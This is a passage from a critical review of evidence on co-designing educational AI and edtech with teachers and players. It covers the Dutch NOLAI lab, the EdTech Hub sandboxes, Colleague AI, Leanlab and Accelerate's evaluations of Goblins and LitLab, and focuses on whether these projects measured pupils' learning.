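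DeSmet and colleagues sorted the games by what players had done during development. Some makers had not involved players at all, and some had only asked them to test a finished version. Others had used participatory design, in which players gave ideas and feedback from an early stage (as informants) or designed parts of the game as equal partners (as co-designers). The researchers expected games made with participatory design to have larger effects. The table gives the average effects in SD, with 95 per cent confidence intervals and the number of studies.

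| Players' part in the design | Health behaviour | Confidence in being able to change | Knowledge, attitudes, skills and similar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 (−0.23 to 1.31), 4 studies | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49), 8 studies | 0.29 (0.16 to 0.41), 16 studies |
| Tested a finished version | 0.52 (0.15 to 0.89), 4 studies | 0.31 (−0.04 to 0.65), 3 studies | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.56), 8 studies |
| Informants or co-designers | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13), 14 studies | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28), 9 studies | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.36), 20 studies |

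Games made with participatory design changed players' behaviour significantly less than games that players had only tested. The tested games' effect of 0.52 SD would move an average player from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, while the participatory games' effect of 0.08 SD would move that player only to the 53rd. Participatory games also did less for players' confidence than games made without involving players. The three groups of games did not differ significantly in their effect on knowledge, attitudes and skills, the outcome closest to school learning.

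Among the participatory games, effects on knowledge and attitudes were larger when players helped design the challenge (0.79 SD, compared with 0.19 for the rest) or the levels (0.77 compared with 0.19). When players co-designed the characters, the effect on behaviour was about zero, compared with 0.11 SD for the other games. Most makers asked players about appearance and story, and few asked about levels. DeSmet and colleagues advise designers to involve users in the parts that matter most to a game's effect, and to rely more on users' ideas and feedback than on full co-design.

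That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers made 41 comparisons between games whose players had helped with a particular element and games whose players had not. Five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The results for challenge come from four studies with 318 participants in total, and those for levels come from three studies with 231.

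### Why the pattern in the games is not causal

The trials randomly assigned people to play a game or not, but nobody randomly assigned games to be made with or without players. The games in the three groups could therefore differ in many other ways, such as subject, budget and the designers' ability. DeSmet and colleagues note that this makes their analysis correlational. For example, a team with too little time to do co-design properly might produce a weak game, and the analysis would count it against co-design.

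Study size is another possible explanation. The four behaviour studies of games that players had only tested averaged about 108 participants, while the 14 studies of participatory games averaged about 573. Small trials tend to report larger effects, partly because those with unremarkable results are less likely to be published. DeSmet and colleagues found signs of this publication bias in the results on knowledge and attitudes. Study size also complicates the favourable finding about challenge, because the studies behind it averaged about 80 participants and the comparison studies averaged 486.

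DeSmet and colleagues also did not know whether the designers had used what players told them. Some of the games may have had focus groups that changed nothing, and these would still count as participatory. Of the 22 games with detailed records, only six had involved players continuously or at several stages. The meta-analysis therefore measures whether designers consulted players. A funder learns the same thing when a developer reports having held workshops.

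Still, the result is evidence against the claim that involving users reliably makes products much more effective, since no sign of such an effect appears across 44 studies of knowledge, attitudes and skills. The health game studies do not show whether involving teachers would work better, since teachers know more about teaching than players know about changing habits.

A fair experiment would be difficult to run. DeSmet and colleagues cite the argument that designers often discover what matters only during the participatory process, so they can't specify the version without users in advance. A software team could get around this by saving the prototype as it stood before teachers saw it, then spending the same number of extra months improving one copy with teachers and another without them. Randomly assigning classes to the two finished versions would separate the effect of the teachers from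 the effect of the extra work. Lumilo's software let its researchers swap one alert for another, so they could have run a smaller version of this test by comparing the original error-based alert for struggling pupils with the one teachers had refined.

### Recent design research still seldom measures learning

*Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five 2026 papers on generative AI in education from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. One interviewed instructors about AI tutors, one built a tool with which teachers can make simulations, one asked teachers what AI would do to educational inequality, one explored a design with learners, and one proposed a theory. None measured whether learners had changed. The five papers were picked as background rather than through a systematic review, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they fit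 the Stanford finding that strong studies of learning are rare.

Zahra and colleagues then tried to fill the gap themselves. In two postgraduate research-methods courses, students used a chatbot instructed to reply with questions instead of answers. The research team and the instructors redesigned assignments so that students had to state and defend a position before consulting the chatbot. Twenty of the 26 students agreed to take part. The study had no comparison group, and two other courses that were meant to take part supplied no usable data.

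Over the semester, students' ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 204 to 229 points, or about 0.6 SD. Students in one course also rated themselves much better at tasks such as checking code written by AI. Eleven students in that course answered three questions with right and wrong answers before and after, and their results did not change significantly.

The data from Zahra and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that self-ratings rose while performance did not. The students' ratings of their critical thinking and of their awareness of their own thinking did not rise significantly either. The three questions that tested performance left little room for improvement, since 9 of the 11 students already had one right at the start and all 11 had another right. On the third question, which had the larger rise, the number of students who answered correctly went from 7 to 10. Zahra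 and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect anything but large changes.

The chat records are more informative. Only about a quarter of students' messages stated the student's own view, but the design required a position only at the start of a conversation, so compliance was probably higher than that. The instructors had helped write this requirement into the assignments, but the software did not enforce it. Students ignored about a quarter of the chatbot's questions, and some pasted in their instructor's questions one after another. About 28 per cent of the submitted records were empty or did not show who had written what. Zahra and colleagues recommend a system that cannot proceed until the student has entered some reasoning.

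A second phase is under way, with clearer guidance for instructors and objective tests in place of self-ratings.

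## The Dutch AI education lab and the EdTech Hub sandboxes

Governments and aid donors now fund co-design on a larger scale than most university research teams can afford. The Netherlands has a national lab with ten years of funding. EdTech Hub, a research partnership supported by British aid, the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and UNICEF, ran three trials of four months each in Pakistan, Rwanda and Tanzania. Both programmes start from problems that teachers describe, but neither has yet reported whether pupils learned more.

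### A national lab with schools in its governance

The National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) began in 2022 at Radboud University in Nijmegen. In a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Inge Molenaar and Sleegers report that the lab has €80 million in funding over ten years from the National Growth Fund, a Dutch public investment fund. Another €63 million is in reserve for scaling up "evidence based prototypes". Molenaar directs the lab, so the chapter is partly an argument for her own programme.

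Nine partners steer NOLAI: four universities, three boards that run groups of schools, and two regional business agencies. Companies join individual projects. Of the eleven labs that Molenaar and Sleegers compared, only NOLAI included school boards in its governance. None of the nine partners represents pupils or parents.

Each year NOLAI collects questions from schools about what AI might do for them, and turns some into projects. NOLAI says a project takes about three years, one for each phase. In the concept phase, teachers and researchers analyse the problem and design the teaching side of the tool. In the development phase, the team builds a working prototype. In the validation phase, it tries the prototype in several classes and schools. Molenaar and Sleegers want this last phase to assess effects on "learning outcomes or other learning metrics", if possible with randomised trials,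 though "other learning metrics" could include many things.

### The director's case for co-creation

Molenaar and Sleegers describe the development of educational AI as fragmented. Researchers develop algorithms with little idea of how a class would use them. Companies struggle to reach teachers and often know little about teaching, and schools lack the expertise to specify what they need. As a result, innovations pass from university to company to school, and the people who will use them are involved last. Molenaar and Sleegers want all three groups to work together from the start of a project.

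For that, the groups need a common language, and the chapter offers two models. The first divides an AI tool's work into detecting, diagnosing and acting. A maths program might detect a pupil's answers, diagnose which kinds of sum she has mastered, and act by choosing her next exercise or showing her teacher a chart. The second is a six-level scale that runs from full control by the teacher to full control by the AI. With these models, a teacher who knows nothing about algorithms can tell a developer that she wants a diagnosis but will decide for herself how to act on it. At first, Lumilo's teachers wanted roughly this from their smart glasses.

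The argument is convincing about tools that don't fit classrooms but weaker on learning. Molenaar and Sleegers conclude that collaboration with users is necessary "to ensure uptake and future scaling", which is a claim about adoption. They compare the eleven labs by partners, goals, funding and way of working, but not by what pupils gained, so any claim about learning has to wait for the validation phase.

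NOLAI's *Educational AI works better with teachers!*, an article for school staff, has the same gap. It says quality improves when teachers help frame the problem and make the teaching choices, and it draws on market research. It also asks teachers to buy Dutch products and support Dutch companies. That may suit a growth fund, but pupils benefit only if the Dutch product is at least as good as the alternatives.

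### Why the first project stopped

In the lab's first year, teachers most often asked for a single dashboard. Dutch primary teachers use several programs that track pupils' progress, each with its own display, and combining them takes time. The project mAIchart PO (PO is the Dutch abbreviation for primary education) began in September 2023 with three school organisations and researchers from Utrecht University and the HAN University of Applied Sciences.

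The team decided that a complete picture of every pupil was too much for three years and limited the project to maths, at first for children of about eight to ten. *mAIchart A Learning Analytics Tool for Primary School Educators* (2024) describes a planned system that would collect pupils' records from the different programs, replace their names with codes, analyse the data and show teachers what it inferred about each child's progress. The researchers also drew up profiles of typical teachers to work out who needed which information and when.

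Merging the data was hard because some programs produce text and others produce graphs, at different levels of detail. Teachers would also have needed training. In NOLAI's *mAIchart PO and the importance of companies in co-creation*, the project's manager, Annelies Wiggers, points out that a teacher who changes the settings might change the dashboard's results.

NOLAI then stopped the project because it had no company to build the dashboard. The team had expected to bring in developers during the first phase, but finding them took longer than planned. Wiggers now calls starting without a company "a great loss". Molenaar and Sleegers, however, had described what appears to be the same project as already including two companies, one for adaptive learning software and one for assessment. Several companies have since shown interest, and NOLAI plans to start again with a new partnership.

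NOLAI deserves credit for publishing this. But nobody had tested whether the dashboard benefited pupils, so the decision to stop was not based on that, and work is restarting because teachers still ask for it. Earlier evidence on giving teachers more information is mixed. Lumilo helped pupils learn more, but the AI summaries that Lim and colleagues tested did not. Another three years of co-design may or may not produce a dashboard that helps pupils learn more.

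### What NOLAI's validation has measured

NOLAI launched its first ten projects in 2023 and has since started 26. When it published its second yearly magazine in September 2025, NOLAI described the first projects as still under way. Its accounts of its projects include no results on pupils' learning for any prototype.

On a NOLAI list of 18 co-creation projects, eight are labelled "learning gain" and eight "motivation", with some overlap. Four have the stated aim of saving time.

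The clearest test of learning comes from a project outside the eight. It began in a staffroom at ROER College Schöndeln in Roermond, where economics teachers had noticed that pupils of about 13 or 14 on a pre-vocational track could not do percentages. Maurice Geraedts, one of those teachers, describes how it started in NOLAI's *Percentage Calculations Tailored*. The University of Groningen contributed scientific expertise, and the company StudioVO provided a large bank of questions.

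The tool differs from many practice programs mainly in how it chooses the next exercise. Those programs give each pupil one rating and each exercise another, as in chess, and match the two. In *AI in het onderwijs*, a set of slides on the research, Taatgen objects that knowledge has more than one dimension. His model records the probability that an exercise needs each of several skills and the probability that a pupil has each skill. To get the exercise right, the pupil must have all the skills it needs. Suppose x + 2 = 8 needs addition and equations, and a pupil has a 0.9 chance of having mastered addition and a 0.5 chance for equations. If the two are independent, her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A single rating would show only that she is middling, whereas this model shows that she should practise equations.

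The pilot was to last eight weeks. Pupils would take a test in the first week, practise for seven weeks with either the new model or the algorithm of Rekentuin, an existing Dutch practice program, and then take another test. Two teachers would run the pilot and two colleagues would supervise the control group. Neither Taatgen nor NOLAI reports a result.

This design is better than that of most co-design projects, but the trial is small. If each of the four teachers had a class of 25, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.56 SD, or perhaps 0.4 SD with a good pretest. Allowing for the similarity between classmates would raise both figures. The 19-university trial found a difference of 0.26 SD. Because both groups practise on a screen, a difference would show which algorithm chooses exercises better, but not whether the tool beats an ordinary lesson or whether starting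 with teachers improved it.

Taatgen's slides report a better pass rate, but that result comes from an earlier study with the publisher Noordhoff on maths in vocational colleges, not from NOLAI.

Geraedts hopes that the finished tool will have levels, avatars and badges. These might make pupils practise more, or distract them. The same eight-week design could test this by giving badges to one group and not the other.

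### Choosing which prototypes to scale up

From 2027, NOLAI will develop its most promising prototypes into products. It is already trying out this stage with Snappet Copilot, which suggests how to adapt arithmetic lessons to a class and lets the teacher accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The pilot started in four schools of Lucas Onderwijs, one of NOLAI's partner boards, with 20 more to follow. According to NOLAI's *From co-creation to co-implementation*, teachers, developers and researchers meet every six weeks to improve the tool and how schools use it. The pilot's listed aims are sustainable innovation, a method for scaling up and a marketable product.

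NOLAI doesn't say what makes a prototype "promising". If results on learning arrive late, the lab will have to choose prototypes by what schools and companies think of them. That kind of selection was very weak in the invented example in the first section.

Two ministries commissioned the research firm Dialogic to examine whether NOLAI is on course and whether the assumptions behind it hold up. Dialogic's *Midterm Review NOLAI* describes a study based on documents, interviews and the lab's self-evaluation, with a report due by the end of October 2026. Dialogic still lists the study as ongoing. The review can show whether projects are late or badly run, but it will collect no test scores.

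### Three sandboxes and one hypothesis

EdTech Hub's programme was much shorter. EdTech Hub's January post, *Behind the Screen* (2026), hypothesised that if teachers have a meaningful part in shaping how AI is used, "we will unlock more learning". The final report from June, *Teachers-in-the-Lead* (Burgess, 2026), expands the hypothesis to predict more effective and equitable approaches that improve teachers' well-being, the quality of teaching and pupils' learning.

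Three organisations each had four months to test it. They worked in sprints, short rounds in which developers change something, watch what happens and decide what to change next. Each also had a question of its own:

| Partner and country | Its question | What Burgess reports |
|---|---|---|
| Taleemabad, Pakistan | Does designing AI tools with teachers raise uptake and improve outcomes? | Lesson plans made, active users, ratings, planning time |
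| Rising Academies, Rwanda | If a tool cuts planning time, do teachers spend more time on instruction and teach better? | What teachers used the tool for, including the share of conversations with a translation request |
| Aga Khan Foundation, Tanzania | How can AI strengthen teachers' support for each other and their professional development? | Teachers' confidence with AI, attendance at peer meetings |

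The right-hand column doesn't answer the Rwandan question at all. Nothing in it comes from a pupil, either.

### What the teachers changed

Teachers had real influence in all three countries. In Pakistan, Taleemabad's designers spent a month in schools, where they took registers, planned lessons and phoned parents. They found that many teachers taught several grades at once, sometimes all five, though they had assumed that most taught one at a time. The team therefore built Lesson Genie, a WhatsApp chatbot that writes lesson plans for mixed-grade classes from the government textbook. Teachers then asked for plans in Urdu as well as English and for the time each activity would take. They also noticed that the chatbot sometimes used the wrong pages because textbook editions differed, so Taleemabad let them check the page with a photo.

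In Rwanda, 13 teachers and four school leaders worked on Tari, another WhatsApp chatbot. Rising Academies expected them to plan lessons with it, but they mostly used it for help with English. English has been the language of instruction in all primary grades since 2019, and many teachers trained in French. Some rehearsed their pronunciation with Tari before the children arrived. They found its American accent hard to relate to, so the developers recorded one of the teachers and made that the default voice.

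In January, EdTech Hub reported that the chatbot Tari now worked entirely in English at the ministry's request, although earlier versions had supported Kinyarwanda. Teachers wrote to it in Kinyarwanda anyway. The developers saw this in the usage data, went back to the schools to ask why, and built a translation feature. Between 30 and 40 per cent of conversations now include a translation request. Teachers got the design changed, against the ministry's preference, by using Kinyarwanda despite the English-only rule.

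The Aga Khan Foundation started without a tool. It brought 28 volunteer teachers together for a three-day workshop, where they used Lovable, an AI app builder, to make prototypes that would help colleagues learn from each other. Four teams tested their ideas in schools for eight weeks. All four shifted to preparing lessons, mostly with ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM. They asked the tools for a lesson plan by subject, topic and grade, corrected it and shared it on WhatsApp. One teacher, who had been paying 20,000 Tanzanian shillings a trip to get help with a subject outside his training, no longer needed to travel.

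The Tanzanian teachers, who had the most freedom, largely chose general tools that anyone can use. In a toolkit for developers and ministries, EdTech Hub argues that platforms built around a country's curriculum tend to do better than a plain chatbot, because teachers don't have to do the adapting. That may be true for teachers who are new to AI, but Walker and colleagues found that educational AI tools do not always outperform general-purpose chatbots, and the Tanzanian teachers' choices are consistent with that finding.

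### What the figures can support

Burgess reports that Lesson Genie cut planning from about an hour to one or two minutes. The hour is teachers' estimate from before the tool existed. The one or two minutes covers only producing a plan, which teachers still had to read and adapt.

The totals were also modest. In about 100 days, the chatbot made 514 plans for 200 teachers, or about 2.6 each. Even if every plan saved a full hour, the average teacher saved less than three hours over the whole period, though teachers had reported spending more than an hour a day on planning. Many joined late, as the group grew from 17, so the most active must have saved more. Burgess also reports 36 daily active users, but 36 teachers making one plan a day would have made 3,600 plans in 100 days. The figure must come from a busy period or include people who opened the chatbot without making a plan.

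Taleemabad believes co-design explains why Lesson Genie spread from teacher to teacher faster than an earlier product it had introduced from the top down. It may be right, but Lesson Genie also ran on an app teachers already had and did a chore they disliked, which may have helped it spread.

In Tanzania, attendance at peer meetings rose by 56 per cent in one experiment and doubled in another. Burgess warns against crediting the AI, because several things changed at once. One team planned a blind comparison in which colleagues would score teaching materials made with and without AI, but Burgess gives no result.

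Burgess writes that the link between teacher-led design and learning is "yet to be determined", and that cutting teachers' workload while keeping learning the same would be a real gain. That is fair, but the sandboxes did not show this gain because they didn't measure whether learning stayed the same. In a semester-long Turkish trial by Sungu and colleagues, which the toolkit cites, scores fell among pupils whose teachers were weaker and had an AI assistant.

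The way the sandboxes used the hypothesis also makes it hard to refute. According to the toolkit, developers with a good hypothesis could describe "a result that would tell you it was wrong". Yet when the Tanzanian teachers dropped peer learning for lesson preparation, Burgess counted this as the hypothesis working as intended, because teachers had steered AI towards their real problems. Sticking to peer learning would presumably have counted too. A drop in pupils' scores could have counted against the hypothesis.

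### Shiksha Copilot and the paperwork

A larger project in India gives a better view of what teachers do with a lesson planner. *Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that government schools in Karnataka used between December 2024 and March 2025. The study involved 1,043 teachers of grades 5 to 10.

An organisation with more than 22 years' experience in the state's schools first held focus groups with 29 teachers. The teachers needed lesson plans that matched the state curriculum, suited classrooms with little equipment and followed the 5E model, a sequence of five lesson stages that the education department requires. In the finished system, an AI model drafts each plan from the textbook, one of 23 human curators checks and corrects it, and the teacher then adapts it. Plans in English were reliable, but the Kannada translations needed a lot of editing.

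Teachers used the plans for their lessons and for the written records that school authorities demand as proof of preparation. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues found that the tool reduced planning time and stress and encouraged more activities in class, though staff shortages and administrative work limited how much teaching could change. None of the study's three research questions concerns what pupils learned.

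Teachers who used the tool for paperwork were using it as intended. They had asked for plans in the official format, and the designers made fitting administrative documentation a principle. But a count of plans doesn't separate those that went straight into a file from those that replaced a teacher's own preparation. Filed plans neither harm pupils nor directly help them, but replacing a teacher's preparation could do either. In Tanzania, teachers must keep lesson plans on paper, so they had to copy out the AI's version by hand. Dropping that requirement would save time even without AI.

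The Indian project was large enough to measure its effect on learning. If the researchers had randomly chosen half of the 1,043 teachers to start a term later and given all the pupils the same test, they could have detected a difference of about 0.08 SD. This assumes that each teacher had one class of 30 and that a fifth of the variation in scores was between classes. Having several teachers in the same school would make the trial somewhat less precise. The 19-university trial used this kind of staggered start with 42 instructors.

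### Stopping early, and what the calendar leaves out

These programmes are good at finding out cheaply that a plan rests on a wrong assumption. Taleemabad needed only a month in Pakistani schools to learn that it was about to design for the wrong kind of classroom. Finding out later can be expensive. The EdTech Hub toolkit describes a $70 million South Korean programme of AI textbooks that was meant to reach every school by 2025. Fewer than 30 per cent of schools adopted them, and 87.4 per cent of surveyed teachers felt unprepared to use AI.

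Labs can also stop a weak project before a country has paid for it, but so far they have done so only for practical reasons. NOLAI ended mAIchart PO because it lacked a developer, and the three sandbox partners changed direction without giving up. To stop a tool because pupils learn nothing from it, a lab has to test pupils while stopping is still easy. The percentages project did this in one school in eight weeks.

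Four months is too short to show whether teachers keep using a tool after the novelty wears off. In Roy and colleagues' English trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning, use declined during the trial. The sandboxes also didn't have to settle who would pay later. Burgess points out that AI costs rise with use and that a provider can change its prices suddenly.

NOLAI's three years are long enough to measure learning, and the Snappet pilot is a good place to do it. Dutch primary schools already test pupils regularly for their monitoring systems, so unaided scores exist. NOLAI could randomly choose which of the 20 additional schools start first and compare their arithmetic results with those of the schools still waiting. With only 20 schools, far fewer than the 50 to 70 per group that England's Open Innovation Team recommends, the trial would detect only a large effect. It would still give the lab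 evidence besides teachers' opinions when it picks its products in 2027.

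## Company co-design with American teachers and independent tests of classroom AI

The Dutch lab and the three sandboxes started from problems that teachers described. In the two American projects below, companies brought a product and asked teachers to help improve it. Such projects can fix a slow or confusing tool within weeks. Independent researchers have only recently begun to test whether pupils learn more with these products.

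### Leanlab's route from first trial to impact study

Leanlab Education, a nonprofit in Kansas, has matched school districts with EdTech developers for about ten years. Its work with a company runs roughly in this order:

1. **Validation.** Leanlab and the company write down what the tool should achieve and by what steps, and check whether it solves a problem teachers have.
2. **Rapid-cycle co-design.** Teachers and pupils use the tool in class and comment on it, and the developers change it while the study is still running.
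3. **Feasibility.** Once the product is stable, researchers study how to make it work in ordinary lessons.
4. **Impact.** Researchers run larger quantitative studies of what the tool achieves.

Between January and August 2024, Leanlab Education worked with five companies that make AI tools. Its *Humans in the Loop* describes six studies. Two were literature reviews, and the other four involved teachers and pupils, with more than 40 teachers in all. Leanlab did not name the tools, so a school can't check whether it is paying for one of them.

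Teachers wanted tools that saved them time, helped them adapt work to different pupils and keep pupils interested, and supported planning and feedback. The companies had similar aims but also wanted to improve pupils' results.

The tools often fell short. One took up to an hour to generate lesson plans. Another was slow to produce material for pupils, who lost interest within minutes because it was too simple. GovTech's *Lessons from the Field* reports that the developers of this second tool sped it up and made the material more complex, and that teachers and pupils noticed the changes before the study ended. One teacher told Leanlab it was a relief that "we're not just shouting into the void".

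The most important finding was that two tools meant to adapt to each pupil's level assumed skills that the weakest pupils didn't have. A teacher notices this in the first lesson, but a developer watching average usage could easily miss it. Leanlab recommended more support for these pupils, slower audio and video, and a way for teachers to set the reading level, but it does not report that pupils got these changes or that they helped.

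Leanlab also hopes that co-design will build teachers' trust. Many of the teachers doubted the accuracy of the tools' output, and they had seen enough mistakes to justify their doubts. Some of Leanlab's advice to companies, such as training models on reliable material, would make a tool more trustworthy. But working closely with teachers could raise their trust even if the tool became no more accurate, so evaluations that count trust as a success also need to measure errors.

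Andy Midgette of Leanlab reasonably argues that a product has to be usable before anyone tests its effects widely. But the four classroom studies belong to the first three steps, and Leanlab reports no test of pupils' learning from any of them. A school that hears a tool "went through co-design research" still needs to know which step it reached.

Leanlab Education now wants to do this on a national scale. *Building Responsible AI Testbed Infrastructure for U.S. Education in 2025*, which it wrote with the nonprofit InnovateEDU and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, proposes a network of testbeds that would check both technical accuracy and effectiveness in real classrooms. The plan also includes "investor-friendly commercialization pipelines". Better information from testbeds may well lead investors to fund better products, but a testbed that has to keep investors happy has an incentive to choose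 tests that most products pass.

### Seven weeks with Colleague AI

Researchers at the University of Washington and the company Colleague AI give a much fuller account of a single product, the company's classroom platform, in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025). The platform has four main features. Teaching Aide lets a teacher write instructions for a chatbot that then discusses a topic with each student. A grading tool drafts marking criteria and comments on students' work. AI Tutor answers students' own questions, and Student Growth Insights shows the teacher which questions and mistakes are most common.

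The researchers recruited and paid 25 teachers from four public school districts and one independent school in Washington State. Four withdrew at the start for lack of time. The other 21 used the platform with more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12 over seven weeks in spring 2025. The researchers asked each teacher for five to ten hours a week, or 735 to 1,470 hours in total for the 21 teachers.

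Teachers' comments changed the product. The company renamed its AI Discussion feature because teachers saw it as an assistant. Teachers also said that the chatbot's long replies and many questions overwhelmed younger students. The developers rewrote the AI Tutor's standing instructions to guide students better and followed each reply with two clickable suggestions for what to ask next.

Those suggestions may help a student who is stuck, but they may also spare students the work of deciding what they don't understand, the kind of offloading that worried the Singapore researchers. Comparing the tutor with and without the buttons, using a short unaided quiz afterward, would show which effect is larger.

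Usage was uneven. Eighteen teachers set up 114 Teaching Aide conversations, but one maths teacher of students with special educational needs ran 26 of them in one week, while the other 17 teachers averaged about five each. In the grading tool, an average of 55 per cent of students handed in each assignment. The AI graded nearly all of this work, but only 8.7 per cent of students on average resubmitted any. Resubmission is the best sign in the logs that students acted on the AI's comments. It reached 67 per cent in one class, where the teacher had asked for a first draft and then a revision.

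The teachers' ratings were mostly favourable:

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How engaged were students in the AI conversations? | 18 teachers | High 28%, mixed 66%, low 6% |
| Did the conversations help students learn? | 18 teachers | Yes 35%, mixed 62%, no 3% |
| Were the AI's comments on students' work useful? | 13 teachers | Yes 57%, vague or unhelpful 24%, wrong or misleading 18% |
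| Were the reports on the whole class accurate? | 13 teachers | Completely 53%, partly 47% |
| Would you recommend the platform? | 14 teachers | Average 8 out of 10 |

For the fourth result, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues state that 100 per cent of respondents found the reports factually accurate, but this figure counts "partly accurate" as accurate. Some curious students spent their time testing what the AI could do, and the reports on individual students tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of extra help, which their teachers knew was wrong.

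### When teachers judge the learning

Nobody tested the students, so the nearest thing to a learning outcome is the second row of the table, which reports teachers' impressions. The 3 per cent who said "no" amount to about half of one teacher's vote, because the researchers split the vote of any teacher who reported on several classes.

The researchers' own findings give some reason to doubt these impressions. Teachers who already believed AI was useful planned their activities more carefully and used the tools more deeply. These teachers also judged whether their students had learned, so they might report better results because their lessons were better, because the AI helped, or because they saw what they expected to see.

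Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues write that using AI for brainstorming "improved essay quality" in high-school English, but they did not have anyone score the essays. They acknowledge that they relied on teachers' reports and platform logs, and say that future research should look at students' work.

The researchers came close to a proper test. Because students could opt out, teachers planned every activity in two versions, one with AI and one without, which was most of the extra work involved in a test. The researchers could have asked for student volunteers, randomly assigned which version each did first, and given them all the same ten-minute quiz afterwards. With 300 students in each group, this comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 SD, and a second round with the groups swapped would have made it more precise.

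### The developer as partner, funder and subject

Four of the nine people who wrote the Colleague AI report work for the company, and the school districts signed their research agreement with the company. Public grants paid for the work, including a federal small-business award to a private firm, Hensun Innovation. The report discloses these ties, but they still matter because the people who improve and sell the platform also helped decide what the study would report about it.

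A developer can have three roles in a study of its own product. As a partner, it helps choose the question, the schools and the measures. As a funder, it can decide whether to release the results and whether to pay for a second study. As the subject, it gains or loses sales depending on the result. Co-design needs the developer as a partner, since nobody else can change the software, but this becomes a problem when the same study is also used as evidence that the product works.

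A company can bias a study of its own tool without being dishonest. If it believes in the tool, it will naturally pick enthusiastic schools, send staff to help when something breaks, and suggest a test that covers what the tool teaches. Each choice is easy to defend, but each makes a favorable result more likely.

In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's database of education research. Evaluations that developers had carried out or paid for showed substantially larger average effects than independent ones.

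The possible explanations call for different remedies. Developers might have better programmes, or wait to commission a study until a programme is ready, though Wolf and colleagues report evidence against the idea that the developers' programmes were just more effective. Developers might also give schools more help than a paying customer would get, in which case the effect is real but buyers won't see it. Or the tests might match the product more closely. Gilbert and Soland found a gap of 0.14 SD between researchers' own tests and independent ones, which shows how much that can matter.

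The last explanation is that companies publish their good results and leave the others unpublished. Suppose a tool has a true effect of 0.10 SD, and its maker commissions many sound trials, each with 100 pupils using the tool and 100 not. About one trial in ten will show a statistically significant benefit. If the company publishes only those, the average published effect will be about 0.34 SD, more than three times the true effect. Avoiding this bias requires publishing every trial.

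### Accelerate's promise to publish everything

*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), by Jason Godfrey, data director of the American nonprofit Accelerate, describes evaluations of AI tools that followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states during the 2025–26 school year. Accelerate chose products that schools already used and paired each company with an independent research partner. Every company and district agreed to the study before anyone knew the result, and Accelerate promised to publish a summary of each study, including those with disappointing results.

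Godfrey points to the gap Fesler and colleagues found in American evidence, and adds that evidence for an established product rarely applies to the AI features its maker adds later. He also relates anecdotes from schools, in which a student learning English spent her free time on the language app Immerse instead of playing games, and a sceptical teacher in Newark came round to the writing tool Quill. But he warns that students and teachers may like a tool that does not improve learning.

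All the studies are quasi-experiments, which compare users with similar non-users. They are meant to meet the second-highest of the four levels of evidence in the main US federal schools law. The highest level requires a randomised trial. Results for two tools came out in October and November 2026.

### Goblins: a modest gain among regular users

In Jing Liu's Arizona study of the maths tutor Goblins, pupils who solved at least two problems a week had a 0.11 SD lead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. If Goblins caused the whole lead and the half of the pupils who used it less gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.055 SD.

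Barshay reports that teachers could upload their own problems, and that pupils could talk aloud, in several languages, to a cartoon version of their teacher. Liu thinks this helped to attract English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Teachers' control may have helped too. It lets them stay involved after the design is finished, though the Maryland instructors, who could also adjust their assistant, rarely did.

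Two problems a week is a low threshold, though. Only 6 per cent of pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more usual recommendation for educational software. That is close to the rule of thumb, known as the "five-percent problem", that only about one pupil in twenty uses such software as its makers intend.

### LitLab: a large gain that needs checking

With the second tool, LitLab, pupils in the first three years of school record themselves reading aloud short stories that match their phonics lessons. The AI scores their accuracy and speed, and the teacher sees the results on a dashboard. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SETA-ED in nine Arkansas elementary schools.

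Eighteen teachers volunteered, and pupils whose families agreed used LitLab for just under 14 weeks. The researchers matched these pupils with similar ones in other classes, leaving 208 LitLab pupils and 202 others. On the state literacy test in spring, the LitLab pupils scored 0.38 SD higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.60. An effect of that size would move an average pupil to the 65th percentile.

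Two strengths of the study are that neither LitLab nor the researchers designed the test, and that the researchers registered their plan before they saw any results. They write, with good reason, that the result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence".

One reason for doubt is how little the children used the tool. The median pupil logged about 255 minutes in total, roughly half of what the researchers had planned. Scores rose with the time children spent recording their reading, but only up to about 33 minutes over the whole period. Reading technology has an average effect of about 0.16 SD, so it would be surprising if so little practice produced an effect more than twice that size. The teachers' use of the dashboard doesn't explain the gain either, since pupils whose teachers spent more time on it did not consistently score higher.

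The researchers had planned to compare scores on specific reading skills, but the skills tested differ by grade, so they switched to the overall test score to combine the grades. On the original measure, all nine estimates favoured LitLab, but none was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The switch was sensible, and the samples for each skill were small. Readers know about the switch only because the researchers had registered their plan and Accelerate reported the change.

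In the company's final survey, 69 per cent of the teachers who answered said they would be very disappointed to lose LitLab, though all of them had volunteered to use it. Its scores were a rougher guide to reading ability than teachers might assume. Their correlation with the state test was 0.52, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in test results, and a low score could result from a quiet voice or a noisy room.

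Accelerate translates the gain into two to three months of extra reading growth. For Goblins, it translated an effect less than a third as large, 0.11 SD, into three months. Both conversions can be right, because young children's scores rise much faster in a year than thirteen-year-olds' scores do. But a head teacher who compared the two tools by "months of learning" would misjudge their effects.

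### What matching can't rule out

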